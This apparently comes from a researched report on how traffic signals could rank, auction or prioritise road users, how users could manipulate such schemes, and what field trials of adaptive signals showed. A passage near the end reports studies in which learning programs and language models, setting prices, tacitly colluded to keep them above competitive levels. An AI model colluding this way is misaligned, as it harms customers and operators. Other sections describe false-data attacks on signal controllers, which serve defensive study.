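Private companies run the access systems. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Google will stop running its own on 10 June 2027. Federated Wireless, which had about 85% of the market in June 2026, has warned that a late rush to switch could interrupt service. Google's customers will keep their priority, however, because the Commission sets the tiers and every approved system has to apply them.

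### Multiplying bids by a policy weight

A city that wants to know how urgent trips are, and also wants its own priorities to count, could combine a ranking with an auction. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025), in *Policy-oriented Multimodal Auction-based Traffic Signal Control through Connected Vehicles*, added policy weights to the same kind of auction between phases as in their design for limiting traffic, with a wallet agent bidding for each road user:

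bid = impatience × time needed to cross × value of time

weighted bid = policy weight × bid

The impatience factor rises from about 1 towards 2 as the user waits. A driver who values time at half a cent a second ($18 an hour), needs 10 seconds to cross and has an impatience factor of 1.5 bids 7.5 cents. A cyclist with the same figures makes the same bid, but a policy weight of 3 raises it to 22.5 cents. The phase with the highest weighted total wins.

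Roocroft and Rinaldi tested this in a simulation of an intersection in Bordeaux, using the city's traffic counts from April 2024. Bicycles made up 12% of the morning traffic and 10% of the evening traffic. As the weight on cyclists' bids rose, their delay fell and motor vehicles' delay rose, until further increases made little difference. Average delay also rose, because motor vehicles greatly outnumbered bicycles. It was lowest when cyclists had a weight of 0.1, which in effect ranked them below cars. The city can therefore see roughly how much its preference for cycling adds to total delay.

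At every weight of 1 or more, both cyclists and drivers had less delay than under a fixed-time signal. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the real Bordeaux signal adjusts its green times using detectors and cyclists' push buttons. Roocroft and Rinaldi could not reproduce how it works because the details are confidential.

They also varied how far away cyclists could be when they bid, while drivers could bid only within the default 10 metres. When cyclists had to be within 2 metres, they could hardly compete and their delay rose sharply. As the cyclists' limit increased from 5 to 50 metres, delay fell for both groups, and average payments tripled from about 1 to 3 euro cents. The gain to drivers suggests that the auction worked better partly because it took account of more approaching traffic, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from putting cyclists first.

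Under the payment rule, the winners pay the highest *unweighted* total below their own, and Roocroft and Rinaldi suspect that this may reward untruthful bids. An example confirms it. Suppose a crossing is worth 110 cents to a group of cyclists whose weight is 4, and the turning lane bids 100. If the cyclists bid 110, they win and pay 100. If they bid 30, their weighted total is 120, so they still win, but the turning lane's bid is now above theirs and no longer counts toward the price. If nobody else has bid, they pay nothing. The rule in Carlino and colleagues' auction would fix this by dividing the runner-up's total by the winner's weight, so the cyclists would pay 25 cents whether they bid 110 or 30.

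A weight, like Carlino and colleagues' multipliers, cannot help the bus if nobody bids on behalf of its passengers. The city would have to do so, and choosing the size of its bid amounts to choosing the bus's rank.

### A pass for some of the vehicles

Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2025), in *Urban Priority Pass*, propose a scheme that needs no bids at the light. A limited share of vehicles holds a pass for a set time and area, and cameras or window stickers identify them. Each phase then gets a score:

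score = (1 − τ) × number of vehicles + τ × number of vehicles with a pass

The factor τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight a pass has. When τ is 0, the controller only counts vehicles. When τ is 0.8, an ordinary car scores 0.2 and a car with a pass scores 1, the same as five ordinary cars. No phase stays red for more than 120 seconds.

The city could give passes to buses and ambulances, cyclists, low-income drivers with long commutes, or taxis and delivery vans. It could also sell them, in which case Riehl and colleagues would share the proceeds among drivers without a pass. They acknowledge that handing passes out by category would require public debate.

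In a simulated grid of nine intersections, the best results came when about 20% of vehicles had a pass and τ was about 0.8. Compared with a max-pressure controller that ignored passes, traffic flow fell by at most 1.25% and speed by at most 1.75%. When the team scaled the results up to a day in Manhattan, pass holders had up to 45% less delay and everyone else up to 31% more.

Those last two figures are hard to reconcile with a negligible loss of efficiency. About 23% of drivers held a pass in the Manhattan calculation, so if both changes happened together, the average delay over all vehicles would rise by about 13%. Because both figures are maximums, the real increase may be smaller, but much of the benefit to pass holders clearly comes from delaying drivers without a pass.

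The recommended setting would also fail to give the late bus priority. The formula counts a bus with thirty people as one vehicle, so with a pass the bus scores 1, while the eight cars on the main road score 1.6 even if none of them has a pass. The bus would go first only if τ were above 0.875. A city that wanted buses to come first would have to raise τ for everybody or give buses a larger weight.

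### Urgent trips that fit no category

The main objection to rankings is that people in the same category have very different needs. Iio and colleagues argue that preemption and transit priority don't account for how much each person values their time, which varies with the purpose of the trip and how much time they have to spare. A bus full of people in no hurry may get priority over a driver who is about to miss a job interview.

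They propose instead to keep a light green until the accumulated bids on the red side exceed what the green side would lose if the light changed. In their simulation, this produced more benefit, measured by the users' own bids, than a pre-timed signal with similar green times, and queues stayed about the same length. They did not compare it with bus or ambulance priority, so the result shows that urgency matters but not how much of it those categories miss.

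Supporters reply that the list already covers the most serious cases. Someone who is very ill can call an ambulance, and a trained person then decides how urgent the case is. A city can also refine its list, for example by giving home nurses a pass while they are on call. Someone has to issue each kind of pass and check for misuse, so a city can add only a limited number of them. A driver going to a job interview would still get no priority, and many supporters think this is right, because a driver's private hurry is a poor reason for a public signal to make other people wait. That is a judgement about what public roads are for, and someone who thinks a missed interview matters as much as a late bus has no reason to accept it.

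The Texas rule is similarly coarse. It ranks a data centre by its size and its connection to the grid, regardless of what its computers are doing.

### Competition for a higher rank

Once a ranking exists, every group has a reason to try to move up it, which could undermine the scheme. In the Priority Pass simulations, the more vehicles held a pass, the less each holder gained and the more everyone else lost. If every vehicle had one, the formula would reduce to the number of vehicles, and the pass would be worthless. Yet there is a reasonable case for each of the groups that Riehl and colleagues suggest, and taxi firms and delivery companies can afford to press theirs.

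Such contests are already under way over spectrum and electricity. Supporters of the Citizens Broadband Radio Service fear that the government will auction the band or allow higher power levels, which could disrupt users of the free bottom tier (Neenan, 2026, *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*). In Texas, large power users have fought a separate rule on how their equipment must behave during grid disturbances. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, they argue that ERCOT has no authority to regulate them, and an industry representative estimated that complying would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt.

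Supporters answer that groups will lobby under any system, and that a published list at least lets everyone see who has moved up. The July 2026 order is some evidence that a ranking can withstand lobbying, since well-funded developers asked for a lighter duty and the commission refused. It is only one case, though, and the legislature had already given the commission a firm basis for refusing. Fixed limits, such as the cap of seven licences in a county, also help. A weight like Adam's, which staff can change while the signal is running, would make quiet favours easier unless the operator published every change.

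### Living next to a hospital

Priority lists can also favour people by accident. When a utility spares a hospital from power cuts, it usually spares every home on the same feeder, although those homes need power no more than others do. Suppose a town has ten equal feeders and the utility must keep two off at any time. If all ten take turns, each is off 20% of the time. If three are spared because they supply critical sites, each of the other seven is off about 29% of the time. Bus priority at traffic lights causes a milder version of the same problem, because cars travelling alongside the bus share its extra green time while people on a crossing street with no bus service wait longer.

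Even without a set order of priority, the physics of the grid can concentrate power cuts. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) found that the physically optimal cuts fall unfairly on particular regions. It therefore adds a limit based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone bears the same share and approaches 1 when a few bear nearly everything.

A simpler remedy appears in *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2024), which deals with utilities that switch off lines to prevent fires:

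cuts in one area ≤ 20% × total cuts

The operator can choose another percentage, and can set lower limits for areas with low incomes, poor infrastructure or little preparation for emergencies.

Spreading the cuts across districts can make the total larger. Suppose a line is overloaded by 60 megawatts, and each megawatt cut relieves it by one megawatt in the district next to it but by only half a megawatt elsewhere. The smallest total cut is 60 megawatts, all in the district next to the line. If no district may bear more than half of the total, the utility has to cut 40 megawatts there and 40 elsewhere, which is a third more.

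*Sharing the Load* (2022) lets the operator choose how much of this extra loss to accept. The program first limits the risk of wildfire, because fairer cuts could otherwise leave dangerous lines switched on. It then uses a weight between 0 and 1 to balance the total cut against fairness. Its measure of fairness also counts earlier cuts, so an area that lost power on Monday has a stronger claim to keep it on Tuesday.

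## Whether private requests can be believed

Priority lists, auctions and credit schemes all depend on what users report about themselves. An ambulance reports that it is on a call, and a wallet agent reports what its driver will pay. A controller that minimises total delay doesn't need these reports, but it does need to know where vehicles are, and in newer designs the vehicles report their own positions. All of these reports come from people or companies that want the green light.

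People making requests can cheat by misstating what a crossing is worth to them, or by sending false data about who and where they are. Companies that bid in markets have also profited from bids that contained no false statements.

### Bidding less than the crossing is worth

In Vasirani and Ossowski's auction, the winners pay what they bid. The researchers assume that the more a driver is willing to pay, the more the driver values the crossing. But a driver who pays the full bid does better by bidding less than the crossing is worth, which economists call *bid shading*. In the example of the four claimants, the crossing is worth 100 cents to C. If C bids 100, it wins but gains nothing. If C bids 81, it still beats the main road's 80 and gains 19 cents.

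C doesn't know what the main road will bid. Suppose C thinks that the main road's total could be anything from 0 to 100 cents, all equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100 and leaves C ahead by 100 − b:

expected gain = b × (100 − b) ÷ 100

C's best bid is 50 cents, for an expected gain of 25 cents. But the main road bids 80, so C loses, and the green light goes to the group that values it less. This would not happen if everyone lowered their bids by the same fraction, because the order of the bids would stay the same. In practice, drivers make different guesses about their rivals' bids, and the manager can't tell whether a low bid comes from a driver in no hurry or from one trying to pay less.

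A second-price auction removes C's reason to bid below its true value, because C's bid then decides whether it goes but not what it pays. Vasirani and Ossowski kept the first-price rule but closed another loophole. A driver whose arrival time changes may withdraw a bid and submit a new one, but the new bid can't be lower than the old one. Otherwise a driver could block a slot early with a high bid and then rebook it for less.

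### Letting the other drivers pay

The second-price rule works less well when drivers share a bid. Suppose that going now is worth 15 cents, not 10, to each of the eight drivers on the main road. If they all bid honestly, their total of 120 beats C's 100, and each pays 12.5 cents and comes out 2.5 cents ahead. But if one driver bids nothing, the other seven still win with 105, so that driver crosses for free and comes out 15 cents ahead, while the others pay about 14.3 cents each. If a second driver does the same, the total falls to 90 and C wins. All eight then wait, although going now was worth more to them in total than to C.

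Smaller understatements also save drivers money. Carlino and colleagues split the price in proportion to the bids, so a driver who bids 10 cents instead of 15 leaves the total at 115 and pays 8.7 cents instead of 12.5. Rey and colleagues classify this auction as truthful when the manager knows all the bidders in advance. The example suggests that this is true only for drivers who bid alone.

Carlino and colleagues based their rule on the work of the economists Clarke and Groves, who would charge each person only for the harm that their own bid does to others. Under the original idea, the eight drivers would pay nothing, because any seven of them would have won without the eighth. Free riding would then bring no advantage, but drivers could cheat in pairs. Suppose that going now is worth only 10 cents to each main-road driver, so that C should win by 100 cents to 80. If two of the eight bid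 50 cents each, the main-road total rises to 160 and C has to wait. Neither of the two pays, because the total without just one of those two bids would still be 110, which is enough to win.

Drivers who pay for the car ahead also risk wasting their money. In an example from Carlino and colleagues, a driver at the front of a lane bids 30 cents and the driver behind adds 20. Together they beat a rival lane's bid of 40 cents, and they pay 24 and 16 cents. The driver behind moves up one place but must then bid again, and new arrivals in other lanes could outbid that driver repeatedly. Carlino and colleagues' general-purpose wallet therefore never pays for the car ahead. This protects the owner's money, but an owner in a hurry cannot speed up the queue in front.

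The simulated drivers all used the same wallet with different budgets. Carlino and colleagues acknowledge that agents in a real market would try to strategise, so their results don't show how well the auction would work if drivers tried to pay less.

### An honest price when cars keep arriving

Rey and colleagues looked for a price that would keep drivers honest even though nobody knows which cars will arrive next. In their model, each driver bids once, on reaching the front of a lane. The junction serves one car a second, always the highest bidder among those at the front. The manager knows how likely a car is to arrive in each lane and how drivers' values of time are distributed. Each driver wants to keep this sum as small as possible:

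driver's cost = value of time × expected wait + payment

The driver pays the expected cost of the delay to others. One part of the payment covers lower bidders already at the front of other lanes, and the other covers lower bidders likely to arrive before the driver's effect on the queue has worn off.

Rey and colleagues work through a junction with three lanes. A driver values time at $7 an hour, or about 0.19 cents a second, while other drivers' values are spread evenly between $5 and $10. One of the other two lanes has a higher bidder at the front and the other has a lower bidder. The higher bidder goes first, which takes a second. There is then a one-in-three chance that a new car takes its place, and a three-in-five chance that this car also bids higher. The driver therefore has a one-in-five chance of waiting another second and facing the same odds again:

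expected wait = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/5) = 1.25 seconds

The payment is 0.45 cents, of which 0.32 is for the lower bidder already there and 0.13 is for cars yet to come. With the cost of waiting, the total is 0.69 cents. If this driver bid the minimum instead, they would pay nothing but would expect to wait 4.12 seconds, which would cost them 0.80 cents.

A driver who bids too high overtakes some people who value time more than the driver does, and pays for their delay at their higher rate, so the seconds gained cost more than they are worth to the driver. A driver who bids too low gives up seconds that would have cost less than they are worth. Honest bidding is therefore best for the driver, counting both money and time.

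Rey and colleagues tested this by simulating a million drivers at a four-lane junction. When drivers were charged only for the delay they caused to cars already waiting, some cut their costs by exaggerating their value of time, because the price left out delay to cars that arrived later. Under the new payment, honest bidding gave nearly all drivers their lowest average cost.

But the rule needs good forecasts. In a test with four lanes, the chance of a car arriving each second was 50%, 25%, 15% or 10%, depending on the lane. A simple version of the rule used the average of 25% for every lane, and it kept only the drivers in the 25% lane honest. A fuller version that tracked each lane separately kept drivers in all four lanes honest. However, its calculation time per driver rose from just under 0.1 seconds with four lanes to over 10 seconds with six and over 1,000 seconds with eight, which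 is far too slow for a junction that serves a car every second.

The proof covers only drivers who act alone, and it does not cover bids from people stuck behind the front car. The rule also does not protect low bidders, whose waits grew steeply once more cars arrived than the junction could serve.

A controller that serves the highest bidder is the most vulnerable to drivers misstating what a trip is worth, because it decides by their bids alone. Lin and Jabari's version is especially vulnerable because it pays the drivers who wait. Rey and colleagues note that Lin and Jabari offer evidence, but no formal proof, that it resists dishonest users. Credit schemes discourage exaggeration, because a driver who exaggerates today has fewer credits tomorrow. Neither a controller that minimises delay nor one that follows a public ranking relies on drivers' own valuations of their trips.

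### Reporting the wrong arrival time

Drivers can also gain from false reports when no money is involved. In Dresner and Stone's reservation system, each car reports when it will arrive. Vasirani and Ossowski wrote that drivers have no incentive to misreport this time, but Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) found in *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* that drivers can have an incentive when a manager considers two requests together and lets the car with the earlier reported time go first.

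Suppose one car wants to cross at second 10 and another at second 11, and a crossing takes 4 seconds. If both report honestly, the first car crosses on time and the later car crosses at second 14, 3 seconds late. If the later car can arrive sooner and reports second 9.9 instead, it crosses only 1.1 seconds early, and the first car has to wait until second 13.9. The first car then has a reason to report an even earlier time.

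Sayin and colleagues have the system choose the times for both cars and split the inconvenience equally. One car crosses at 8.5 and the other at 12.5, each 1.5 seconds from its preferred time. Neither can do better by lying, and neither pays any money. However, the result covers only two cars, and both must dislike being early or late to the same degree.

### Cars that aren't there

Most traffic signals today count vehicles with detectors in or beside the road. Detectors buried in the road are relatively safe from remote tampering because they don't send their data by radio. Newer designs rely on *connected vehicles*, which broadcast their position, speed and heading ten times a second. Each message carries a digital certificate, but Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* that this only proves that a legitimate device sent the message,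 not that its contents are true.

If C's driver could pose as ten cars, a controller that counts vehicles would detect ten in the turning lane and eight on the main road, and would give C the green. This would add 180 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 40. C's driver would save 20 seconds, but total delay would be 140 vehicle-seconds higher.

Counting people doesn't solve the problem if cars report their own passenger numbers. An operator could cap each car's claim at five people, but if all eight main-road drivers claimed five, their total of 40 would get priority over the bus's 30. The added delay would then be 640 person-seconds instead of 200. A bus company's automatic counters are much easier to check than the claims of thousands of private cars.

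Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, measured how much drivers could gain from this kind of lie. They simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco, where a reinforcement-learning system controlled 30 traffic signals. Thirty of the vehicles worked together, and each could report itself as up to ten vehicles. The group's average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9. For every second the group saved, the other drivers together lost about 17. The effect on other drivers varied a lot from run to run.

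Each vehicle gained less as more joined the group, because members began to compete for the same lights. That limits how far the cheating would spread, though not by much if vehicles lose nothing by it.

Qu and colleagues suggest stricter certification so that one vehicle can't hold several identities, monitoring for unusual reports, and retraining the signals often so that cheaters can't learn how the signals behave. They did not test these defences. Retraining would probably help least, because cars that always claimed to be ten vehicles had already cut their wait to about 2 seconds without learning anything about the signals.

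False reports can also cause delay by holding the green too long for one road. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), fake vehicles on one approach to a simulated intersection raised the average wait from 5.3 seconds to 15.3. That approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66% with ten fake vehicles and 72% with twenty. The signal changed less often, so drivers on the other roads waited longer. The relative effect was largest in light traffic, where waiting rose about sevenfold.

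### How much one false car can do

Three overlapping teams of researchers have tested I-SIG, a signal-control system that the US Department of Transportation sponsored. The department has installed I-SIG in places including Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, according to *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging*, a summary by the security company Trend Micro. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) was the first detailed security analysis of such systems. The other two tests were by Huang and colleagues and by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles*.

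| Study | False data | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Messages from one vehicle | 68% |
| Huang and colleagues | One invented vehicle at a time | 19% |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to ten invented vehicles at a time | 23% |
| Feng and colleagues | One invented vehicle per cycle, all real cars connected | 23.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | One invented vehicle per cycle, half of real cars connected | 17.6% |
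| Feng and colleagues | One invented vehicle suggesting a long queue, half of real cars connected | 8.7% |

The 68% increase is the most worrying figure because it leaves traffic worse off than it would be without I-SIG. The system normally cuts total delay by 27%, so 100 hours of delay becomes 73. Adding 68% raises that to about 123 hours. Huang and colleagues' result matters because their simulated attacker had no access to the signal's software or equipment, so keeping the control method secret is a weak defence.

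These results come from simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues used real radio equipment at a University of Michigan test site, but the cars were virtual. Chen and colleagues used a map of a real intersection and an hour of filmed traffic. They explain on their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, that a test with hundreds of real vehicles would have been too costly and ethically questionable. The effect also depends heavily on the circumstances. In an earlier study of false data sent to actuated and adaptive signals, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that some attacks even improved traffic.

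False messages are unlikely to cause a crash directly, because separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting roads from getting green together. The maximum green time still applies and limits the damage from false messages, as it does from broken detectors.

The best-tested defence is to compare vehicles with one another. In their 2022 study, Feng and colleagues trained software on 10 hours of simulated traffic to recognise how cars normally move near the intersection. It then discarded any vehicle whose movements looked too different from the rest. It caught 95% to 100% of the fake vehicles and wrongly discarded 1% to 5% of real cars. Delay stayed slightly above normal, partly because the signal ignored those real cars.

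Stricter software catches more fake cars but ignores more real drivers. A fake car that behaves normally can escape notice, although Feng and colleagues found that such cars usually do less harm. The method works best when many cars are connected, because the software then has more data to compare.

A defence can look much weaker against an opponent who adapts to it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) deals with false traffic data that sends drivers along bad routes. On three simulated road networks, a trained detector reduced the resulting deviations in travel time by 24% to 38% against a worst-case attacker. Fake cars at a signal are a different problem, but the result is a reason not to assume that a 95% detection rate would hold once cheaters had studied the detector.

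Controllers that minimise total delay are the most exposed to false traffic data because they rely entirely on vehicle counts. An auction is less exposed because an invented car that doesn't bid has no effect on the total bids. A city can avoid most of the risk by keeping detectors in the road and using messages from vehicles only as a supplement.

### Posing as an ambulance

A public ranking makes a few kinds of message very valuable to send. Feng and colleagues note, without measuring the delay, that a driver who posed as an emergency vehicle could get priority while other people waited a long time. If C's driver did this in the running example, the other 39 people would each wait 20 seconds longer, a total of 780 person-seconds. This excludes any added delay during the several cycles that a signal may need to return to its normal plan after preemption.

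Such misuse is an old problem. In 2005 the US Congress made it a federal crime for unauthorised people to use the transmitters that change traffic signals for emergency vehicles.

Giving some users priority over others is the position most exposed to impersonation, but also the easiest to defend against it. A city has a limited number of ambulances and buses, so it can issue each one a secure key, compare the traffic signal's log with the dispatcher's records, and cancel any key that someone misuses. This gets harder with every group that gains priority, because the city has more keys to protect and more holders who might use one off duty.

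### Real bids that exploit the rules

Some of the most expensive manipulation involves no false data. A leading example from electricity is a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan that sold power from plants that usually cost too much to run. According to a July 2013 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power markets in the United States, the Commission's investigators found that the subsidiary had used 12 bidding strategies between September 2010 and November 2012 to make grid operators in California and the Midwest pay it premium rates.

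A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Grid operators often promise to make up the difference when a plant they schedule does not earn back its costs. Suppose a plant costs $50 an hour to run and its electricity sells for $30, so the operator's software should leave it off. If the owner offers the electricity for $10, the software schedules the plant. If the rules then treat its costs as $100, the operator pays the owner the $70 difference, and the owner makes a profit of $50 an hour from a plant that should have been idle.

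JPMorgan's subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

People could abuse any scheme that pays for waiting. In Lin and Jabari's system, each main-road driver could receive 11.25 cents for letting another vehicle go first. An empty self-driving car loses almost nothing by waiting, so a company could send cars to busy junctions just to collect the money. Where the winner pays the loser in credits, empty cars could similarly earn credits for a passenger to spend later. Limiting balances would reduce the gain, as would letting only occupied cars earn.

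A bidder with several things to sell can also gain by holding one back. In 2016 and 2017, the Federal Communications Commission bought licences from 175 television stations for about $10 billion so that it could sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. The price it offered each station fell each round as long as enough others were still willing to sell.

Suppose a company owns two stations that are each worth $10 million to it. If it offers both at auction, the price falls to $12 million each and it gains $4 million. If it withholds one, the price might stop at $20 million, and it would gain $10 million on the other. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2017) estimated from simulations that this tactic could raise total payments to stations by about 22%. The estimate shows that owners had an incentive to withhold stations, but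 it doesn't show whether they did.

A company with a fleet of taxis could use the same tactic as a buyer. Suppose it owns C and three of the eight cars on the main road. If those three bid nothing, the main road's total drops from 80 cents to 50, and C pays 50 cents instead of 80. The three cars lose nothing, since they would have had to wait anyway.

### Bidding software that learns to collude

Companies may not have to plan such tactics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the higher level.

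The auction rule appears to affect how learning programs bid. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) found that programs in first-price auctions often settled on bids well below what the item was worth to them, while programs in second-price auctions did not. Telling the programs afterwards what bid would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive. Second-price auctions therefore have another advantage at junctions, besides their effect on shading.

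Language models can reach the same result without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices for competing firms. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

None of these experiments involved traffic, and most had only a few bidders who met repeatedly. The drivers at a junction change all the time, which should make collusion harder. But if two or three companies supplied most of the wallet agents, their software would bid against each other all day at every junction in the city. Serving the highest bidder is the position most vulnerable to collusion, because low bids save the companies' customers money and cost the operator revenue. Low bids also hide which trips are urgent, and the main reason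 to hold an auction is to find that out.

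## Who gained and who waited under adaptive signals

Adaptive signals have run on real streets for decades, unlike bidding and credit schemes for traffic lights. Most are designed to reduce delay, so they provide the best field evidence of who gains and who waits when software sets the lights.

The published gains are hard to compare because each depends on how good the old signals were, who measured the gain, and whose time they counted.

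| Deployment | Compared with | Who measured | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2012 | Timed plans at rush hour, actuated signals at midday | The developers | Drivers on the 12 busiest routes |
| Mercer Street, Seattle, 2017 | Time-of-day plans | The city and its consultants | Drivers along the corridor |
| 15th Avenue, Seattle, 2025 | The same signals with adaptive control off | The city | Drivers and buses |
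| Google's Green Light, since 2023 | Mostly signals that don't adapt | Google | Drivers, by number of stops |
| Sidaokou, Beijing, 2026 | Apparently fixed timing | Not stated | Drivers |
| Chaoyang, Beijing, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Drivers |

None of the six produced a figure for how long people on foot waited, although in Pittsburgh and Seattle they complained about it.

### Pittsburgh

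Surtrac's developers at Carnegie Mellon tested it by timing drives along the twelve busiest routes through the nine pilot intersections, according to the US Department of Transportation summary *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*. They made the runs in March 2012 with the old signals, and again in June with Surtrac on and about 5% more traffic.

Under Surtrac, average travel time fell by 26% and time spent waiting by 41%. The largest gains came at midday, when waiting fell by half. The old signals already responded to detectors at that time of day, so Surtrac improved on more than a fixed timetable.

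Some routes got slower in at least one of the four periods tested, though none got slower in all four. The slower routes were generally ones that the old rush-hour plans had favoured. The runs covered only the busiest routes, so they don't show whether drivers on quieter streets waited longer.

Simek (2022) reported in *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* that pedestrians and cyclists noticed they were waiting longer while cars idled less. Simek attributed this to the system relying mainly on cameras trained on vehicles. Nick Ross, Pittsburgh's chief traffic engineer, told Simek that the first version was "very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive systems.

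Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018), from a county transport programme in Virginia, gives a more positive account, in which the operators responded quickly to the first complaints. By then the network had grown to 50 intersections, and USDOT's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) describes a project to add "pedestrian friendly extensions" to it. That year the Carnegie Mellon lab also built a prototype of PedPal, a user agent for people with disabilities that sends the signal the amount of time the user needs to cross.

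Stephen Smith, who led the work, says that Surtrac's scheduling method applies equally well to pedestrians, but they are hard to detect because they stop, turn round and walk against the flow. In 2022 his team was still looking for better data, including from phones. None of these accounts gives pedestrian waiting times from before or after the changes, so they don't show how much longer people waited or whether the extensions fixed the problem.

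### Mercer Street

In spring 2017 the Seattle Department of Transportation switched on SCOOT along Mercer Street, a main route to the interstate motorway. *Deploying SCOOT in Seattle* (2017), a paper by Siemens, which supplied the system, reports results for 33 intersections. Eastbound trips in the evening rush took 6.2 minutes less on average, and travel times across the busiest hours fell by 21%. Siemens valued the time saved at $4.8 million a year, based on $17.67 an hour, but included no cost for anyone who waited longer to cross the street.

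The gain also depended on the date and the direction. In June 2017, *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) cited city figures that showed an eastbound gain of 2.7 minutes in the evening and 18 seconds in the morning, while the average westbound trip had become slower. Traffic had also fallen, which usually makes trips faster whatever the signals do. The Urbanist (2018), a Seattle news site, found that 7,673 vehicles used the street in the three-hour evening peak in January 2018, compared with about 9,000 in SCOOT's first weeks.

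In *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017), SDOT acknowledged that it had shortened the walk signal to improve traffic flow, while keeping the minimum time needed to cross. The system detected cars, buses and bikes automatically, but people on foot got a walk signal only if they pressed the button. SDOT also said that people had more opportunities to cross Mercer than before.

Ostrow, however, described people waiting more than three minutes to cross, and sometimes pressing the button and still having the signal skip their turn. On a walking tour in May 2017, a group of 35 that included SDOT's director waited several minutes at one corner. Ostrow was campaigning against the system, and these observations describe bad moments rather than averages. But the city had no averages to compare them with, because its evaluation left out pedestrians.

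In June SDOT lengthened the walk signal at six crossings, from 7 seconds to 15 at three of them and to 40 at the others. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* (2017) reported that travel times on Mercer did not get worse over the next two weeks, so the shorter signals had apparently not helped drivers.

This is the closest the field evidence comes to a direct test of whether giving walkers more time delays drivers, but it was an easy case. The six changes lengthened the walk signal for people walking along Mercer, who cross the side streets while Mercer's traffic has a green light, so the extra time fit within the existing green. People crossing Mercer itself need its traffic to stop, and nobody published a test of how much a longer walk signal there would delay drivers.

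The dispute continued after the fix. In *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk*, Ostrow (2018) complained that SDOT still didn't measure pedestrian delay: "It's easy to achieve positive results if you don't measure the negatives." According to The Urbanist, a coalition member, a coalition of local groups asked for no new adaptive signals until the technology could measure and reduce delays to people walking. The city went ahead on nearby Denny Way, but didn't require people to press a button at most major streets there. *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing* (Emery, Chang and Rasmussen, 2021) later made minimising delay to pedestrians a stated aim of city policy.

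### One week off, one week on

Seattle's next test had a better design because it compared the same street in the same season. SDOT's *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025), a report on a federally funded project, covers six adaptive signals on 15th Avenue NE. After tuning the system, SDOT switched it off for a week in spring 2025 and back on for the next, then compared Tuesday through Thursday of the two weeks.

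| Average time | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars northbound, all day | 149 s | 140 s | −6% |
| Cars southbound, all day | 175 s | 156 s | −11% |
| Buses northbound, 5 to 9 am | 112 s | 124 s | +11% |
| Buses southbound, 5 to 9 am | 84 s | 124 s | +48% |
| Buses northbound, 3 to 7 pm | 167 s | 132 s | −21% |
| Buses southbound, 3 to 7 pm | 124 s | 106 s | −15% |

Average delay per vehicle across all approaches, including the side streets, fell from 15.5 seconds to 13.7. The corridor's gain therefore didn't simply come from making side-street drivers wait longer, though delay on one of those streets could still have risen.

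Buses did well in the evening rush and badly in the morning. SDOT suggests that other things affected them, such as how long passengers took to board. That is plausible with only three days of data on each side, but such factors could explain the evening gains just as well.

SDOT calculated that the benefits were 29 times the costs over five years, and 37 times over ten. It counted only the time and fuel saved by people in cars and trucks, and left out pedestrians and bus passengers, including those whose morning trip took one and a half times as long as before.

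The original plan included a check that pedestrian delay stayed the same. SDOT dropped it, saying delay could not be measured meaningfully because every signal in the area now shows a walk sign automatically in each cycle. That reasoning is weak, because how long people wait for the walk sign still depends on the length of the cycle and on when the software starts each phase.

SDOT also tried to make one signal respond to crowds of pedestrians the way adaptive signals respond to queues of cars. At a junction beside a light rail station, cameras would count people over five minutes, and the signal would then run its all-way walk phase more often for the next five. The cameras worked, but when engineers connected them, the signal controller kept failing and going into flashing mode, and the project ended before anyone found out why. According to SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology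 & Safety Improvements* (2025), the city decided to make automatic walk signals its priority everywhere partly because of this attempt.

SDOT had planned to use adaptive control at 31 signals, but only six took part because its existing central software became unreliable whenever communications briefly failed.

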